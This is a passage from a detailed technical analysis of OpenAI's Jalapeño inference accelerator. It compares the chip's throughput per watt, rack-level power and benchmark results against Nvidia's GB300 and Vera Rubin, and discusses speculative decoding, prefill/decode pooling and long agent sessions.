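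Meta's site provides a rough check on these numbers. Dividing 150 megawatts by 83,000 packages gives 1.8 kilowatts each, close to SemiAnalysis's 1.87 kilowatts for the same chip. The match is partly luck, because differences in Meta's setup offset each other. Meta planned for a lower power limit on the chips, but it also put storage and ordinary servers on the site and used twice as many Grace processors as Nvidia's standard design.

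Measured by all-in power, Jalapeño is more efficient than the GB300 on DeepSeek R1 as long as it draws less than 1.77 kilowatts, or 83.4 percent of the GB300's 2.12 kilowatts. On Kimi K2.5, the threshold is 1.63 kilowatts, only slightly above the top of Jalapeño's estimated range.

### SemiAnalysis's chart shows a larger lead

Shan and colleagues plotted throughput per all-in megawatt at the utility connection, and they say Jalapeño "smokes every other chip". Their plot uses multi-token prediction for the rival chips but not for Jalapeño. A lead that large is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 1.1 to 1.3, especially because the estimate uses Nvidia's slower single-token results.

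Much of the difference probably arises because the chart includes the high speeds per user at which Jalapeño's advantage is widest, while the rack estimate applies only to peak throughput. OpenAI's own comparison at peak throughput shows a smaller advantage. ServeTheHome reports that a slide at Hot Chips gave single-token Jalapeño about 1.5 times the throughput per rated kilowatt of a multi-token GB300 on DeepSeek R1. Using rack power instead lowers that ratio to roughly 1.0 to 1.2.

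The chart also depends on how many watts SemiAnalysis assigned to each Jalapeño. Jalapeño keeps its full 1.67 lead on all-in power only if it needs half as much power as the GB300, or 1.06 kilowatts. That is less than the 1.26 kilowatts per chip that SemiAnalysis's rack figures give before cooling.

Another chart in the same article may use rated power. Shan and colleagues say Jalapeño's throughput per megawatt on GPT-OSS is nearly double the GB200's best and more than 50 times the GB200's single-request result. OpenAI got similar ratios, 1.9 and 53.7, by dividing by package ratings. The rack estimate is therefore the safer guide for a site running near peak throughput, despite its rough inputs. Jalapeño's lead is much larger for a service that sells very fast answers, as the chart shows.

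### Why planners reserve power for peaks

The load on a switchboard or cable must stay within its limit at every moment, so a low average doesn't help if the peak is too high. In Meta's buildings, power passes from main switchboards through smaller ones to panels that feed the racks, and Ardestani and colleagues say the power allocated below any device must never exceed that device's rating. Cooling load also peaks, and in the summer of 2025 the cooling load on one of Meta's switchboards briefly exceeded what its planners had assumed.

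The cautious approach is to reserve each rack's full rated power all the time. If a rack has 136 kilowatts reserved but usually draws 110, the other 26 go unused. NVIDIA calls this stranded power. The reserved figure determines how many racks a site can hold, while the average draw determines the electricity bill. SemiAnalysis' *Benchmark metrics* makes the same distinction by describing its provisioned utility power as a capacity model, not a measurement of what the chips drew.

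The average also depends on how busy the chips are. *The xPU-athalon* found that idle A100s and H100s drew about 20 percent of their rated power. If the GB300 is similar, an idle one draws about 280 watts. Benchmarks run at full load don't include this idle power, so a fleet that has less work at night will use more energy per token than those benchmarks show, whichever chip it has.

Operators have several ways to recover stranded power. Meta's planners set power limits on the accelerators before buying them. They also applied a de-rating factor of about 0.90, because the equipment is unlikely to peak all at once. After installation, they found that the racks' power supplies consistently reported more power than the racks used, and corrected the readings with sensors on the upstream panels.

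Nvidia sells software that moves power between accelerators and racks as their needs change. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* says this lets operators run up to 40 percent more GPUs on the same power budget. That is a vendor's best case, and 40 percent more GPUs would not produce 40 percent more tokens if each GPU had less power. Still, a 20 percent gain would cancel most of Jalapeño's estimated rack-level lead, unless OpenAI managed power equally well across its own chips.

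OpenAI has some room to reserve less than 700 watts per chip. If the 130-kilowatt budget for the chip rack assumes 700 watts per chip, reserving 550 instead would free about 19 kilowatts per rack, and the same site could hold 12 to 14 percent more Jalapeños. But the 550-watt ceiling comes from three public models, with prompts and answers of one nominal length. OpenAI would first have to confirm the ceiling on its own models and traffic, or set a firm power limit that slows the chip whenever a heavier job would push it above 550 watts.

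## Where the energy saving comes from and which workloads will show it

At peak throughput, Jalapeño's lead over the GB300 is close to what you would expect from the two chips' rated arithmetic speeds per watt, and much of that advantage probably comes from newer manufacturing. OpenAI's efforts to reduce data movement seem to matter more when each user gets very fast answers. OpenAI has published no results for long agent sessions, which are a large part of today's traffic.

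### Why moving data takes energy and time

A chip sends a bit by charging or discharging a wire, and longer wires take more energy. Reading a number from the memory stacks beside the compute die therefore takes more energy than reading it from a small buffer next to the arithmetic units, and sending it to another package takes even more. Multiplying numbers at 4-bit precision takes very little energy by comparison.

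Each new token has to pass through all of a model's layers in order, and DeepSeek R1 has 61. At every layer, the chip's cores (its separate processing units) repeat the same steps:

1. Each core fetches its share of the layer's weights and the parts of the KV cache it needs.
2. It multiplies them by the numbers that represent the current token.
3. The cores exchange and add up their partial results, because each has only part of the answer.
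4. They wait for the exchange to finish before starting the next layer.

Cores still draw power while they wait. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI said at Hot Chips that cores wait because of long paths to memory, competition for the same memory, and "fences", which hold cores back until earlier memory operations have finished. A large batch hides much of this delay because the chip can work on some requests while data for others is on its way. With only a few users, the chip has little other work to do while it waits.

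### How Jalapeño keeps data close

On a GPU, any core can read any part of the package's memory through a shared system of caches and connections. This makes programming easier but adds delay. Jalapeño instead has 64 groups of cores, each paired with its own slice of memory, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's software assigns the weights and KV cache to slices in advance, so that each group mostly reads from its own.

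The arithmetic units inside the cores form a grid called a systolic array. TechInsights, working from OpenAI's patents, says the weights stay in place in this grid while the input data flows past them, as in Google's TPU accelerators. The chip therefore doesn't have to fetch the same weights again for each input. Shan and colleagues add that Jalapeño can handle smaller blocks of numbers than a TPU, so it leaves less of the grid idle when a model's dimensions don't fit neatly.

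For the exchange in step 3, Jalapeño has a dedicated network for common patterns, such as adding up partial results, and a general network for everything else. Between packages, each chip has 600 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to the other 127 chips in its rack and 200 gigabytes per second to a wider group of up to 2,048.

The same Jalapeño chips handle both prefill and decode, so the KV cache can stay where prefill created it. The two phases use different parts of the chip, and Jalapeño switches off the blocks the current phase doesn't use. OpenAI argues that this uses less power than keeping a separate accelerator for each phase, because an idle accelerator still draws power for its memory and network connections.

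OpenAI has not said how many watts any of these features saves.

### What the specifications predict

The chips' specifications give a rough forecast of the gain. The Jalapeño figures come from ServeTheHome's account of the talk. The GB300's speeds come from Tom's Hardware, which gives bandwidth for the whole 72-package rack. A petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second.

| | Jalapeño | GB300 package | Jalapeño's advantage per rated watt |
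|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power | 700 W | 1,400 W | – |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 13.4 petaflops | 15 petaflops | 1.79× |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 3.85× |
| Memory capacity | 216 GiB | 288 GB | about 1.5× |

Jalapeño has one large compute die and is rated at 700 watts, the same as half a GB300 package. That half provides 7.5 petaflops and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, so Jalapeño has nearly twice the arithmetic speed and nearly four times the bandwidth.

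OpenAI's test is heavy on prefill, which depends mainly on arithmetic, so the 1.79 should be the better guide to peak throughput. The measured gains were 1.67 on DeepSeek R1 and 1.53 on Kimi K2.5. If 1.79 is right for the chips OpenAI tested, Jalapeño got slightly less out of its rated arithmetic speed than the GB300 did. (The 1.9 on GPT-OSS was against the GB200, so it doesn't belong in this comparison.)

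However, the tested chips may have been slower than the specification. Shan and colleagues attribute the 13.4 petaflops to B0, a revised version that was still in the factory in August. OpenAI ran its tests on the earlier A0. They say B0 does about 25 percent more work per watt than A0. If that all comes from faster arithmetic at the same 700 watts, A0 managed about 10.7 petaflops, or only 1.43 times as much arithmetic per watt as the GB300. If the only difference is clock speed, which OpenAI plans to raise from 1.70 to 1.80 gigahertz, A0 managed 1.69 times as much. The specifications therefore imply a gain of 1.4 to 1.8 times, and both measured gains fall inside that range.

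The match could still be partly luck, because neither chip came near its rated speed. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, and each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 74 billion operations. At 13,750 tokens per second, one Jalapeño performs about 1.0 petaflop, or 8 percent of its rated 13.4 petaflops. The GB300 also used about 8 percent of its rating. Attention, which draws on earlier tokens, would add some operations, but most of the arithmetic capacity went unused on both chips. Software, networking and the decode phase must also have limited the result.

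The forecast also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Jalapeño's speed falls to 3.4 petaflops at 8 bits, a quarter of its 4-bit speed. Tom's Hardware lists 10 petaflops for the GB300, but that figure probably assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications. Without sparsity, the GB300 would reach about 5 petaflops, and Jalapeño would be 1.4 times as fast per watt. A model that needs 8-bit arithmetic for much of its work will probably save less energy than the published tests showed.

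### Why very fast answers show a larger gain

Jalapeño's fastest answers came 4.1 times as quickly as the GB300's on DeepSeek R1 and 3.8 times as quickly on Kimi K2.5. Those ratios are close to its 3.85-fold advantage in bandwidth per watt, but the match doesn't show that bandwidth explains the results at high speed per user, because the speed ratios are not per watt. They depend on how many chips share the model, and OpenAI did not publish that number.

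Memory bandwidth does not appear to have limited either system on DeepSeek R1. Generating one token requires reading 37 billion weights, which take up 18.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The GB300's fastest result probably used about eight packages, which can together read 64 terabytes per second. At that rate, reading the weights takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the system took 5.90 milliseconds per token. Jalapeño took 1.43 milliseconds per token, although eight chips could read the weights in 0.15 milliseconds and 32 chips in 0.04. Some weights may use more than 4 bits, and the chips also have to read the KV cache, but these add little for a single request.

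Both systems therefore spent roughly nine-tenths or more of their time on something other than reading weights. The GB300 averaged about 97 microseconds for each of the 61 layers, and Jalapeño about 23. With so little time per layer, delays of a few microseconds add up quickly if they occur each time the cores start a task or wait for each other. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI designed Jalapeño to remove these fixed delays. They also describe software that keeps the whole generation loop on the accelerator, so the host computer doesn't have to start each step.

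This is the best evidence that the design itself matters, but some of the GB300's delay may come from poorly tuned software. An operator who wanted answers this fast from a GB300 would normally turn on multi-token prediction, so Nvidia's engineers have had little reason to optimize the single-token version. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* similarly attributes older Nvidia chips' poor results on a new model partly to a lack of engineering work.

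Shorter delays also explain most of the 104-fold throughput gap on DeepSeek R1, because they let Jalapeño serve a batch at a speed the GB300 reached only with about one request at a time. The difference in bandwidth per watt alone would account for about a fourfold gap. Multi-token prediction on the GB300 narrows the gap to about fourfold, but Jalapeño ran without it, so the match doesn't prove that bandwidth is the cause.

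In its talk, OpenAI forecast that multi-token prediction would make Jalapeño's answers another three to five times faster at the same efficiency, but it showed no measurements.

### Newer parts or better design

Jalapeño has two advantages that any new chip could have had in 2026. TSMC makes it on N3P, a manufacturing process one generation newer than the one it uses for Blackwell Ultra. Jalapeño also uses HBM4 memory, which is newer than Blackwell Ultra's HBM3E.

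HBM4 accounts for a factor of about 2.6 in Jalapeño's bandwidth advantage per watt. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* reports six memory stacks on the package, which works out at 2.57 terabytes per second each, compared with 1 terabyte per second for each of Blackwell Ultra's eight stacks. The other factor of 1.5 comes from OpenAI putting six stacks on a 700-watt package, while Nvidia puts eight on a 1,400-watt one. Multiplying the two factors gives the 3.85 in the table.

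For arithmetic, the best available check is Nvidia's newer Rubin chip, which is made with the same process as Jalapeño. By Shan and colleagues' figures, Rubin is rated at 15 to 19 petaflops per kilowatt, against 19 for Jalapeño. Nvidia reached most or all of Jalapeño's rated efficiency without OpenAI's design, which suggests that the new process accounts for much of the 1.79-fold gain. But Nvidia also redesigned its chip between generations, so Rubin does not isolate the effect of the process either.

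Several other causes of the energy saving are on the compute die, and their effects are hard to separate. Because OpenAI left out training, it could devote more of the die to 4-bit arithmetic. It also used AI to improve the arithmetic circuits, which shrank the matrix units by 10 percent, but a circuit's energy use does not fall in proportion to its size. Separating these effects would take power readings for each part of the chip, or results from a version of the same design on the older process, and OpenAI has published neither.

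Nvidia can buy N3P and HBM4 too, so any advantage that comes from them will last only until OpenAI can buy a newer Nvidia chip that uses them.

### One pool of chips or two

Many operators divide their accelerators into two pools, one for prefill and one for decode, which is called disaggregation. Each pool can use the batch sizes and settings that suit its phase, and a long prompt in one pool cannot delay answers in the other. OpenAI chose to run both phases on the same Jalapeños. This surprised Shan and colleagues because Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs gain significantly from splitting the phases, even when both pools use identical chips.

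The strongest public results for Nvidia's racks rely on separate pools. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) tested several chips on recorded coding sessions and found that the best GB200 and GB300 setups for a large DeepSeek model all used them. AMD's MI355X gained only slightly from separate pools at high throughput and did worse with them when users needed quick answers. The benefit therefore depends on the hardware and its software as well as the workload.

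Sharing chips between the phases can cause serious delays. In one setup that Quilici and colleagues describe, long prompts kept taking priority over other users' half-finished answers. Engineers fixed this by forcing the system to do some decoding between prompts. Output rose by 141 percent, but the typical wait for a first token increased from 36.5 to 59 seconds. OpenAI will have to make the same trade-off when it schedules work on Jalapeño.

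OpenAI's main argument for a single pool is that traffic changes. Suppose an operator assigns 60 of 100 chips to prefill and 40 to decode, which suits the morning's requests. In the afternoon, users want longer answers, and decode becomes 60 percent of the work. The 40 decode chips are now overloaded, so the site can serve only two-thirds of what 100 well-divided chips could, while more than half of the prefill pool sits idle. The operator can move chips from one pool to the other only if both pools use the same kind. Nvidia is moving toward using different kinds, and announced in August that Groq 3 LPX, a separate system for generating tokens quickly alongside Rubin, was in full production.

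Splitting also requires sending the KV cache from one pool to the other for every request, and the cache grows with the prompt. In one case that Quilici and colleagues report, the slowest 1 percent of these transfers took at least 26.74 seconds. A software change cut that to 0.125 seconds, so operators can avoid some of the delay without a new chip.

Shan and colleagues think separate pools can still be better where demand is large, steady and predictable. OpenAI's demand is large, and its daily pattern may be predictable. Peddie writes in *OpenAI's Jalapeño* that a single pool gives consistently higher utilization in practice, but OpenAI had only sample chips at the time and no working fleet to measure.

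The benchmark probably favors processing prompts and generating answers on separate pools of chips, because it keeps a nominal ratio of eight prompt tokens to one answer token throughout, and an operator can tune the two pools for exactly that ratio. If the GB300 results used separate pools, as Nvidia's best results usually do, Jalapeño's lead could widen when the ratio varies. Neither company has published a test of this.

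### Long agent sessions

An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to complete a task, reading files or running commands between calls. Each call usually sends the whole conversation so far plus a little new text. According to Quilici and colleagues, agent work now dominates commercial inference, and OpenAI's business customers have spent more on agents than on ChatGPT since April 2026.

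OpenAI's test sent each request only once, with no earlier conversation. SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark, launched the day before OpenAI published its results, replays 393 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the benchmark keeps the timing, length and repetition of the original requests but replaces their content with artificial text. Each test lasts an hour after a warm-up that fills the caches.

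The median AgentX request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. Most of the input repeats earlier turns, so a system that has kept the KV cache can skip reprocessing it. If 95 percent of the input is cached, about 7,000 tokens still need processing, roughly as many as in OpenAI's test. But if the model attends to its whole context, generating each output token requires reading cached data for about 142,000 tokens, about 18 times as many as in the test. Memory bandwidth therefore matters more relative to arithmetic, which should favor Jalapeño because of its high bandwidth per watt.

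Agents also need enough memory to hold all those caches. Quilici and colleagues compared two Nvidia chips, the B200 and the B300, which has 50 percent more memory. The B300 system could hold about 43 million tokens of cache and found 91 percent of the repeated input in that cache, even with 384 sessions running. The B200 system held 22 million tokens and found 73 percent with 196 sessions, so it had to fetch much more from its host computers' slower memory.

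Jalapeño has about 1.5 times the GB300's memory per rated watt. The ratio falls to between 1.0 and 1.1 when the rest of the rack is included, by dividing each system's total memory by the rack power estimated earlier.

Long sessions could at least use memory that would otherwise sit empty. *RPU* (2026), a paper proposing a different inference chip, points out that operators who add chips to get more bandwidth also pay for memory capacity they may not need, which raises cost and energy use. A rack of 128 Jalapeños has 27 tebibytes of memory, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about half a terabyte at 4 bits each. A few short requests would leave most of the rack's memory empty, but hundreds of agent sessions could fill it.

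The main risk for Jalapeño is software. A cache helps only if a session's next request reaches the chips that hold it. In one GB200 test with the MiniMax M3 model, the system reused 28.8 percent of its input from cache when 96 percent was possible, because requests kept going to the wrong group of chips. Those chips then had to reprocess the session's history, which could be 300,000 tokens long. Jalapeño depends on keeping data in the right memory slice, so OpenAI will need to route returning sessions carefully.

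Short tests can miss this kind of problem. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* reports that AMD's software lacked a function for copying many pieces of cache at once, so using the host computer's memory was very slow. A benchmark with short, unrelated prompts would never have used that function. In another case, engineers raised AgentX output 27 percent just by stopping the software from recompiling its code for each new context length. Gains of that size are large compared with Jalapeño's published lead of 1.5 to 1.7 times over the GB300.

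Neither OpenAI nor SemiAnalysis appears to have published AgentX results for Jalapeño by early December. Results for Nvidia's chips show that specifications may be of little help in predicting how Jalapeño will do. In November, NVIDIA (2026) reported results from MLPerf Endpoints, another benchmark that includes long agent sessions. With each user getting at least 50 tokens per second, the GB300 handled about 37 tokens per second per kilowatt on the very large model Kimi K3. Provisional results for Rubin were more than ten times higher, even though its rated arithmetic speed per watt is less than twice the GB300's. Jalapeño's lead on agent work could likewise turn out much larger than 1.7, or its new software could eliminate it.

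### OpenAI's own models and the code each one needs

OpenAI says that Jalapeño's advantage "widened further" on its own frontier models in internal tests, and suggests that the design becomes more valuable as workloads grow. It gave no figures and did not name the models or the measure it used. The claim is plausible because OpenAI can adapt its own models to the chip, which it could not do with the three public ones. But the public results don't show larger models gaining more. Kimi K2.5 is larger than DeepSeek R1 and had a smaller peak gain over the GB300. Until OpenAI publishes numbers, the public ratios are a better basis for estimating the saving.

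Each new family of models also needs new kernels, the small programs that carry out individual steps such as attention. Some Jalapeño kernels are about 3,000 lines of hand-tuned code. The chip's memory design makes them harder to write because the cores must request data before they need it. If a request is late, the cores sit idle and the chip loses some of its advantage. TechInsights considers the immature software a weak point.

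OpenAI relies on AI to do most of this work. Its coding agent Codex, running a model called GPT-Astra, helped engineers get the three public models running at high speed within two months. None of them was in the chip's original plan, and OpenAI had no Jalapeño code for DeepSeek's unusual form of attention until it prepared for the benchmark. On selected parts of GPT-OSS, kernels written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by OpenAI's experts, though the whole model would speed up by less.

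This is quick for a new chip, but two months is a long time for a model that OpenAI may soon replace. TechInsights expects the company to put new or heavily used models on Jalapeño and leave existing services where they are. Heavy use would quickly justify the work, while a little-used model might stay on Nvidia hardware and save no energy.

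## Comparing with the hardware OpenAI could buy instead

OpenAI plans to start installing Jalapeño by the end of 2026, but most of the chips will arrive in 2027. The fair comparison is therefore with the best hardware OpenAI could install in 2027, with both running the software that operators normally use. OpenAI's main tables use Nvidia's previous generation and leave out a common technique for speeding up answers. With that technique turned on for the GB300, Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 falls from 1.67 times to about 1.5 times. The choice of hardware matters more, because Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks probably handle more tokens per watt than Jalapeño at peak throughput, though Jalapeño seems to stay ahead when each user needs very fast answers.

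The GB300 ratios are still useful for deciding whether to replace OpenAI's existing racks, but they overstate what Jalapeño adds in a new building.

### How speculative decoding works

Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of each pass through the large model by having a much smaller draft model guess ahead. ServeTheHome describes the example OpenAI gave at Hot Chips, which produces up to eight tokens per pass:

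1. The draft model runs seven times and guesses the next seven tokens.
2. The large model checks all seven guesses in a single pass. It can work on them in parallel, as it does with a prompt, because the guessed tokens are already there.
3. The system keeps the guesses up to the first one the large model rejects, throws away the rest, and adds one token from the large model itself.

A pass therefore adds between one and eight tokens, depending on how good the guesses are. If the large model accepts each guess with probability p, the average is:

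1 + p + p² + … + p⁷

That comes to 2.0 tokens when 50 percent of the guesses are right, 4.2 at 80 percent and 5.7 at 90 percent. The gain is larger for predictable text, such as boilerplate code.

Speculative decoding requires extra arithmetic, because the large model checks guesses that it may reject. This hardly matters with few users, when most of the chip's arithmetic units are idle. On a full system, the checking competes with other users' requests, so the gain is smaller. Speculative decoding also doesn't speed up prefill, which is a large share of the work in a test with eight prompt tokens for every answer token.

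### Jalapeño against a GB300 with multi-token prediction

Nvidia's best DeepSeek results use multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding. At Hot Chips, OpenAI compared a GB300 using multi-token prediction with a Jalapeño generating one token at a time. According to ServeTheHome, Jalapeño handled about 1.5 times as many mixed tokens per rated kilowatt at peak, and the GB300's end-to-end delay was 2.2 times as long.

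Comparing these ratios with the single-token ones shows that multi-token prediction raised the GB300's peak throughput by about 11 percent (1.67 ÷ 1.5) and cut its shortest delay from 5.99 seconds to about 3.6. It therefore helped much more when the system was nearly empty than when it was full.

This test is easy to confuse with OpenAI's main tables, which used single-token prediction on both chips. ServeTheHome confused them, but it also reported that Jalapeño's margin narrowed in the later comparison, which shows that the GB300 had not used multi-token prediction all along. There are also two results of about 1.5, one for Kimi K2.5 with single-token prediction on both chips and one for DeepSeek R1 with multi-token prediction on the GB300 only.

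| Comparison | Jalapeño's setting | Rival's setting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main tables (1.9, 1.7 and 1.5 times) | Single-token | Single-token |
| OpenAI's additional DeepSeek R1 test (1.5 times) | Single-token | Multi-token |
| SemiAnalysis's main chart | Single-token | Multi-token |
| SemiAnalysis's comparison with Vera Rubin | Single-token | Multi-token |

OpenAI will presumably use speculative decoding on Jalapeño too. If the chip gains the same 11 percent at peak as the GB300 did, its lead on DeepSeek returns to about 1.67. Shan and colleagues expect the technique to make tokens three to five times cheaper. A gain that large is plausible at a fixed, high speed per user, but the GB300 gained far less at peak throughput. For a full data center, a reasonable range for Jalapeño's lead by rated power is 1.5 to 1.7.

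Software for Nvidia's chips is also getting faster at serving individual users. TileRT, an open-source program, keeps the whole decoding loop running on the accelerator instead of launching thousands of small kernels one after another. OpenAI takes a similar approach on Jalapeño. SemiAnalysis tested TileRT on eight B200 accelerators with the model GLM-5, using 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. TileRT reached 340 tokens per second for one user. The previous record was 181, on a GB300 system with multi-token prediction.

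TileRT could serve only one request at a time in that test, and it supports few models. But two Chinese companies, Xiaomi and Z.ai, already sell fast services that run on it. The test result suggests that some of Jalapeño's speed advantage comes from software that Nvidia's customers could also use.

### What Vera Rubin offers

Vera Rubin NVL72 is the successor to the GB300 rack, with 72 Rubin accelerators and 36 of Nvidia's new Vera processors. Nvidia began shipping production units in August 2026, the month OpenAI published its results from sample chips. Shan and colleagues call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair" because of this timing and because Rubin uses the same new generation of memory as Jalapeño.

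Shan and colleagues rate each Rubin compute die at 17.5 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic and 900 to 1,150 watts. A package has two dies, so its rating is 1,800 to 2,300 watts, depending on the configuration.

Its all-in power is harder to find, but cost and throughput figures in Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, imply one. At 350 tokens per second per user, they put the cost of a Rubin package at $3.57 an hour and the cost of a million output tokens at $4.18. One package must therefore produce about 237 output tokens per second. They also give 70,703 output tokens per second per megawatt at the same speed, which is enough for 298 packages:

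1,000 kilowatts ÷ 298 = about 3.4 kilowatts per package

The table uses that figure for Rubin and the estimate of 1.4 to 1.6 kilowatts for Jalapeño. Jalapeño's arithmetic speed is for the B0 revision.

| | Jalapeño (B0) | Rubin package |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power | 700 W | 1,800–2,300 W |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 13.4 petaflops | 35 petaflops |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | about 22 TB/s |
| Estimated all-in power | 1.4–1.6 kW | about 3.4 kW |
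| Arithmetic per all-in kilowatt | 8.5–9.5 petaflops | about 10.4 petaflops |
| Bandwidth per all-in kilowatt | 9.7–10.9 TB/s | about 6.7 TB/s |

Per watt of rated chip power, Jalapeño matches or beats Rubin on arithmetic. Rubin is 10 to 20 percent ahead once the rest of the system is included, because Jalapeño needs more supporting equipment for each watt of chip. Jalapeño still has about 1.5 to 1.6 times Rubin's bandwidth per watt. These figures favor Rubin for long prompts and full batches, and Jalapeño for small batches and fast answers.

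### Where the figure of 5.4 times comes from

Shan and colleagues say that Vera Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of GB200. Dividing that by Jalapeño's 1.9 times over the same chip would not show how Rubin compares with Jalapeño, because the two figures come from different models and different parts of the curve.

The Rubin data came from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia hardware. In July it published the first measurements from a Vera Rubin rack, a pre-production unit running DeepSeek R1 with multi-token prediction and separate pools for prefill and decode. It reported up to 10 times as many tokens per second per megawatt as GB200. SemiAnalysis had not verified the data.

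Ibarra and colleagues found that the tenfold figure depended on an old baseline. CoreWeave had compared Rubin with GB200 results from 2025, when the GB200's software was much less developed. Ibarra and colleagues replaced those results with InferenceX results from July 2026 and converted everything to output tokens per all-in megawatt. On that measure, Rubin produced close to 2 times as much as the GB300 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about 4 times as much at around 200.

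Rubin's 5.4-fold lead appears at 300 tokens per second per user. In the body of their article, Ibarra and colleagues describe it as a lead over the GB300 and say the GB200 cannot reach that speed. In the opening, they describe it as a lead over the GB200, and Shan and colleagues repeated that version in August. Either way, the figure comes from the edge of the older chip's range, where the GB300 can serve very few users. Jalapeño's 104-fold lead has the same weakness. For a data center at peak throughput, Rubin's lead over the GB300 is about twofold.

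### Does Jalapeño beat Rubin?

Shan and colleagues compared single-token Jalapeño with CoreWeave's multi-token Rubin results and found that Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt. They show the lead only in a chart and don't give a figure for it. They found that the two cost about the same per token.

Shan and colleagues also tried to compare the chips when their software was about the same age, using results from July 2026 for Rubin, August 2026 for Jalapeño and 2025 for GB200, when it was also new. New accelerators usually speed up a great deal in their first year as engineers tune the code, so a new chip can look worse against an old one than it will later.

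For GB200, this choice conflicts with the July article, which argued that results from the same period are more useful to anyone buying capacity now. That approach suits OpenAI's decision better, since nobody installing a GB200 today would run last year's software. At low speeds per user, Rubin's lead was just under 3 times against the 2025 results and about 2 times against current ones, so a year of software work made the older chip up to 1.5 times as fast.

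Rubin is a fair comparison for Jalapeño under either rule. Both sets of results are from the summer of 2026, and the designs went to the factory in October 2025 for Rubin and November for Jalapeño. Their software may not be equally mature, however. Rubin can run kernels written for Blackwell, which gives Nvidia a head start, while OpenAI had to write everything from scratch. Shan and colleagues nevertheless think OpenAI has progressed faster. One reason for their view is that Nvidia had not yet let them test Rubin and publish the results.

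The bigger problem is that Jalapeño's lead over Rubin is hard to reconcile with other published figures. OpenAI and SemiAnalysis both compared their chosen chip with a GB300 running DeepSeek R1 with multi-token prediction, at the same prompt and answer lengths. That makes the GB300 a common yardstick:

| Operating point | Rubin's lead over GB300, all-in power | Jalapeño's lead over GB300, rated power | Jalapeño's lead over GB300, estimated rack power |
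|---|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput | about 2 | 1.5 | 1.0–1.2 |
| About 170 tokens per second per user | roughly 3–3.5 | 3.6 | 2.3–2.8 |

Rubin's figure in the second row is interpolated between its leads at 100 and 200 tokens per second. Jalapeño's figure comes from the SemiAnalysis test of the GB300 at 167 tokens per second, which almost certainly used multi-token prediction.

At peak throughput, Rubin is ahead whether we use the rack estimate or the rated power for Jalapeño. At about 170 tokens per second per user, Rubin is slightly ahead using the rack estimate, but the two are about even using Jalapeño's rated power.

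At higher speeds, Jalapeño almost certainly produces more output tokens per megawatt than Rubin. Rubin produces 96,446 output tokens per second per megawatt when each user gets 300 tokens per second. Jalapeño produces about 600,000 to 680,000 per all-in megawatt at 169 tokens per second per user, assuming one token in nine is an output token. Its throughput per megawatt would have to drop by about 85 percent between 169 and 300 tokens per second per user to fall below Rubin's, which is unlikely for a chip that can reach 700 tokens per second per user.

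So Shan and colleagues are probably right about fast services and wrong about full batches, unless Jalapeño's supporting equipment uses much less power than their own rack figures suggest. Rubin probably leads at peak, but the size of its lead is less certain. The common yardstick gives an estimate of 1.7 to 2 times, while the specifications give only 1.1 to 1.2. Multi-token prediction on Jalapeño would narrow the gap.

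### What the B0 revision could change

Shan and colleagues expect B0 to do about 25 percent more work per watt, but as of August the factory had not yet delivered any B0 chips to measure. The higher clock speed that Tom's Hardware reported would add only 6 percent, so most of the expected gain must come from other changes.

If the forecast is right and applies equally to every model, Jalapeño's single-token leads by rated power would rise as follows:

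| Model and Nvidia chip | A0, measured | B0, projected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, against GB200 | 1.90 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, against GB300 | 1.67 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K2.5, against GB300 | 1.53 | 1.9 |

The benefit to a whole data center depends on how B0 achieves its 25 percent gain in output per watt. If each chip does 25 percent more work at 700 watts, the rack's output per watt also rises by 25 percent, because the host computers and switches need no extra power. If each chip instead does the same work at 560 watts, it saves 140 of the 1,260 to 1,410 watts that the rack draws per chip, so the rack's output per watt rises by only 11 to 13 percent.

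Even in the better case, Jalapeño would trail Rubin at peak throughput. A 25 percent gain would raise its throughput per watt of rack power to between 1.2 and 1.5 times that of a GB300 using multi-token prediction, and using multi-token prediction on Jalapeño too might raise it to about 1.6 times. Rubin had already reached about 2 times the GB300's figure in July, on early software that Nvidia is still tuning.

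### Nvidia's reply

The day after OpenAI published its results, an analyst asked Jensen Huang about Jalapeño on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Huang didn't dispute any of its numbers. He called chips like it "inference-specific chips for one cloud or one service", and said Nvidia's hardware can run in any cloud and handle every stage of a model's life, from preparing data to serving agents. He was certain that OpenAI and other AI companies would remain customers.

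General-purpose accelerators are valuable to OpenAI because it can move them from inference to training or run them in someone else's data center abroad. But it serves so many requests that it could keep a large number of inference-only chips busy all the time. Huang's argument is weaker against adding some Jalapeños than against replacing all of OpenAI's Nvidia hardware, which OpenAI has no plan to do.

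On the same call, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 generation. Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA* gives this as a maximum for agent work, so it is consistent with the gain of about 2 times on DeepSeek R1. Together, the figures imply that Rubin's advantage is much larger on agent work than in the DeepSeek R1 test, though the larger figure is Nvidia's own best case.

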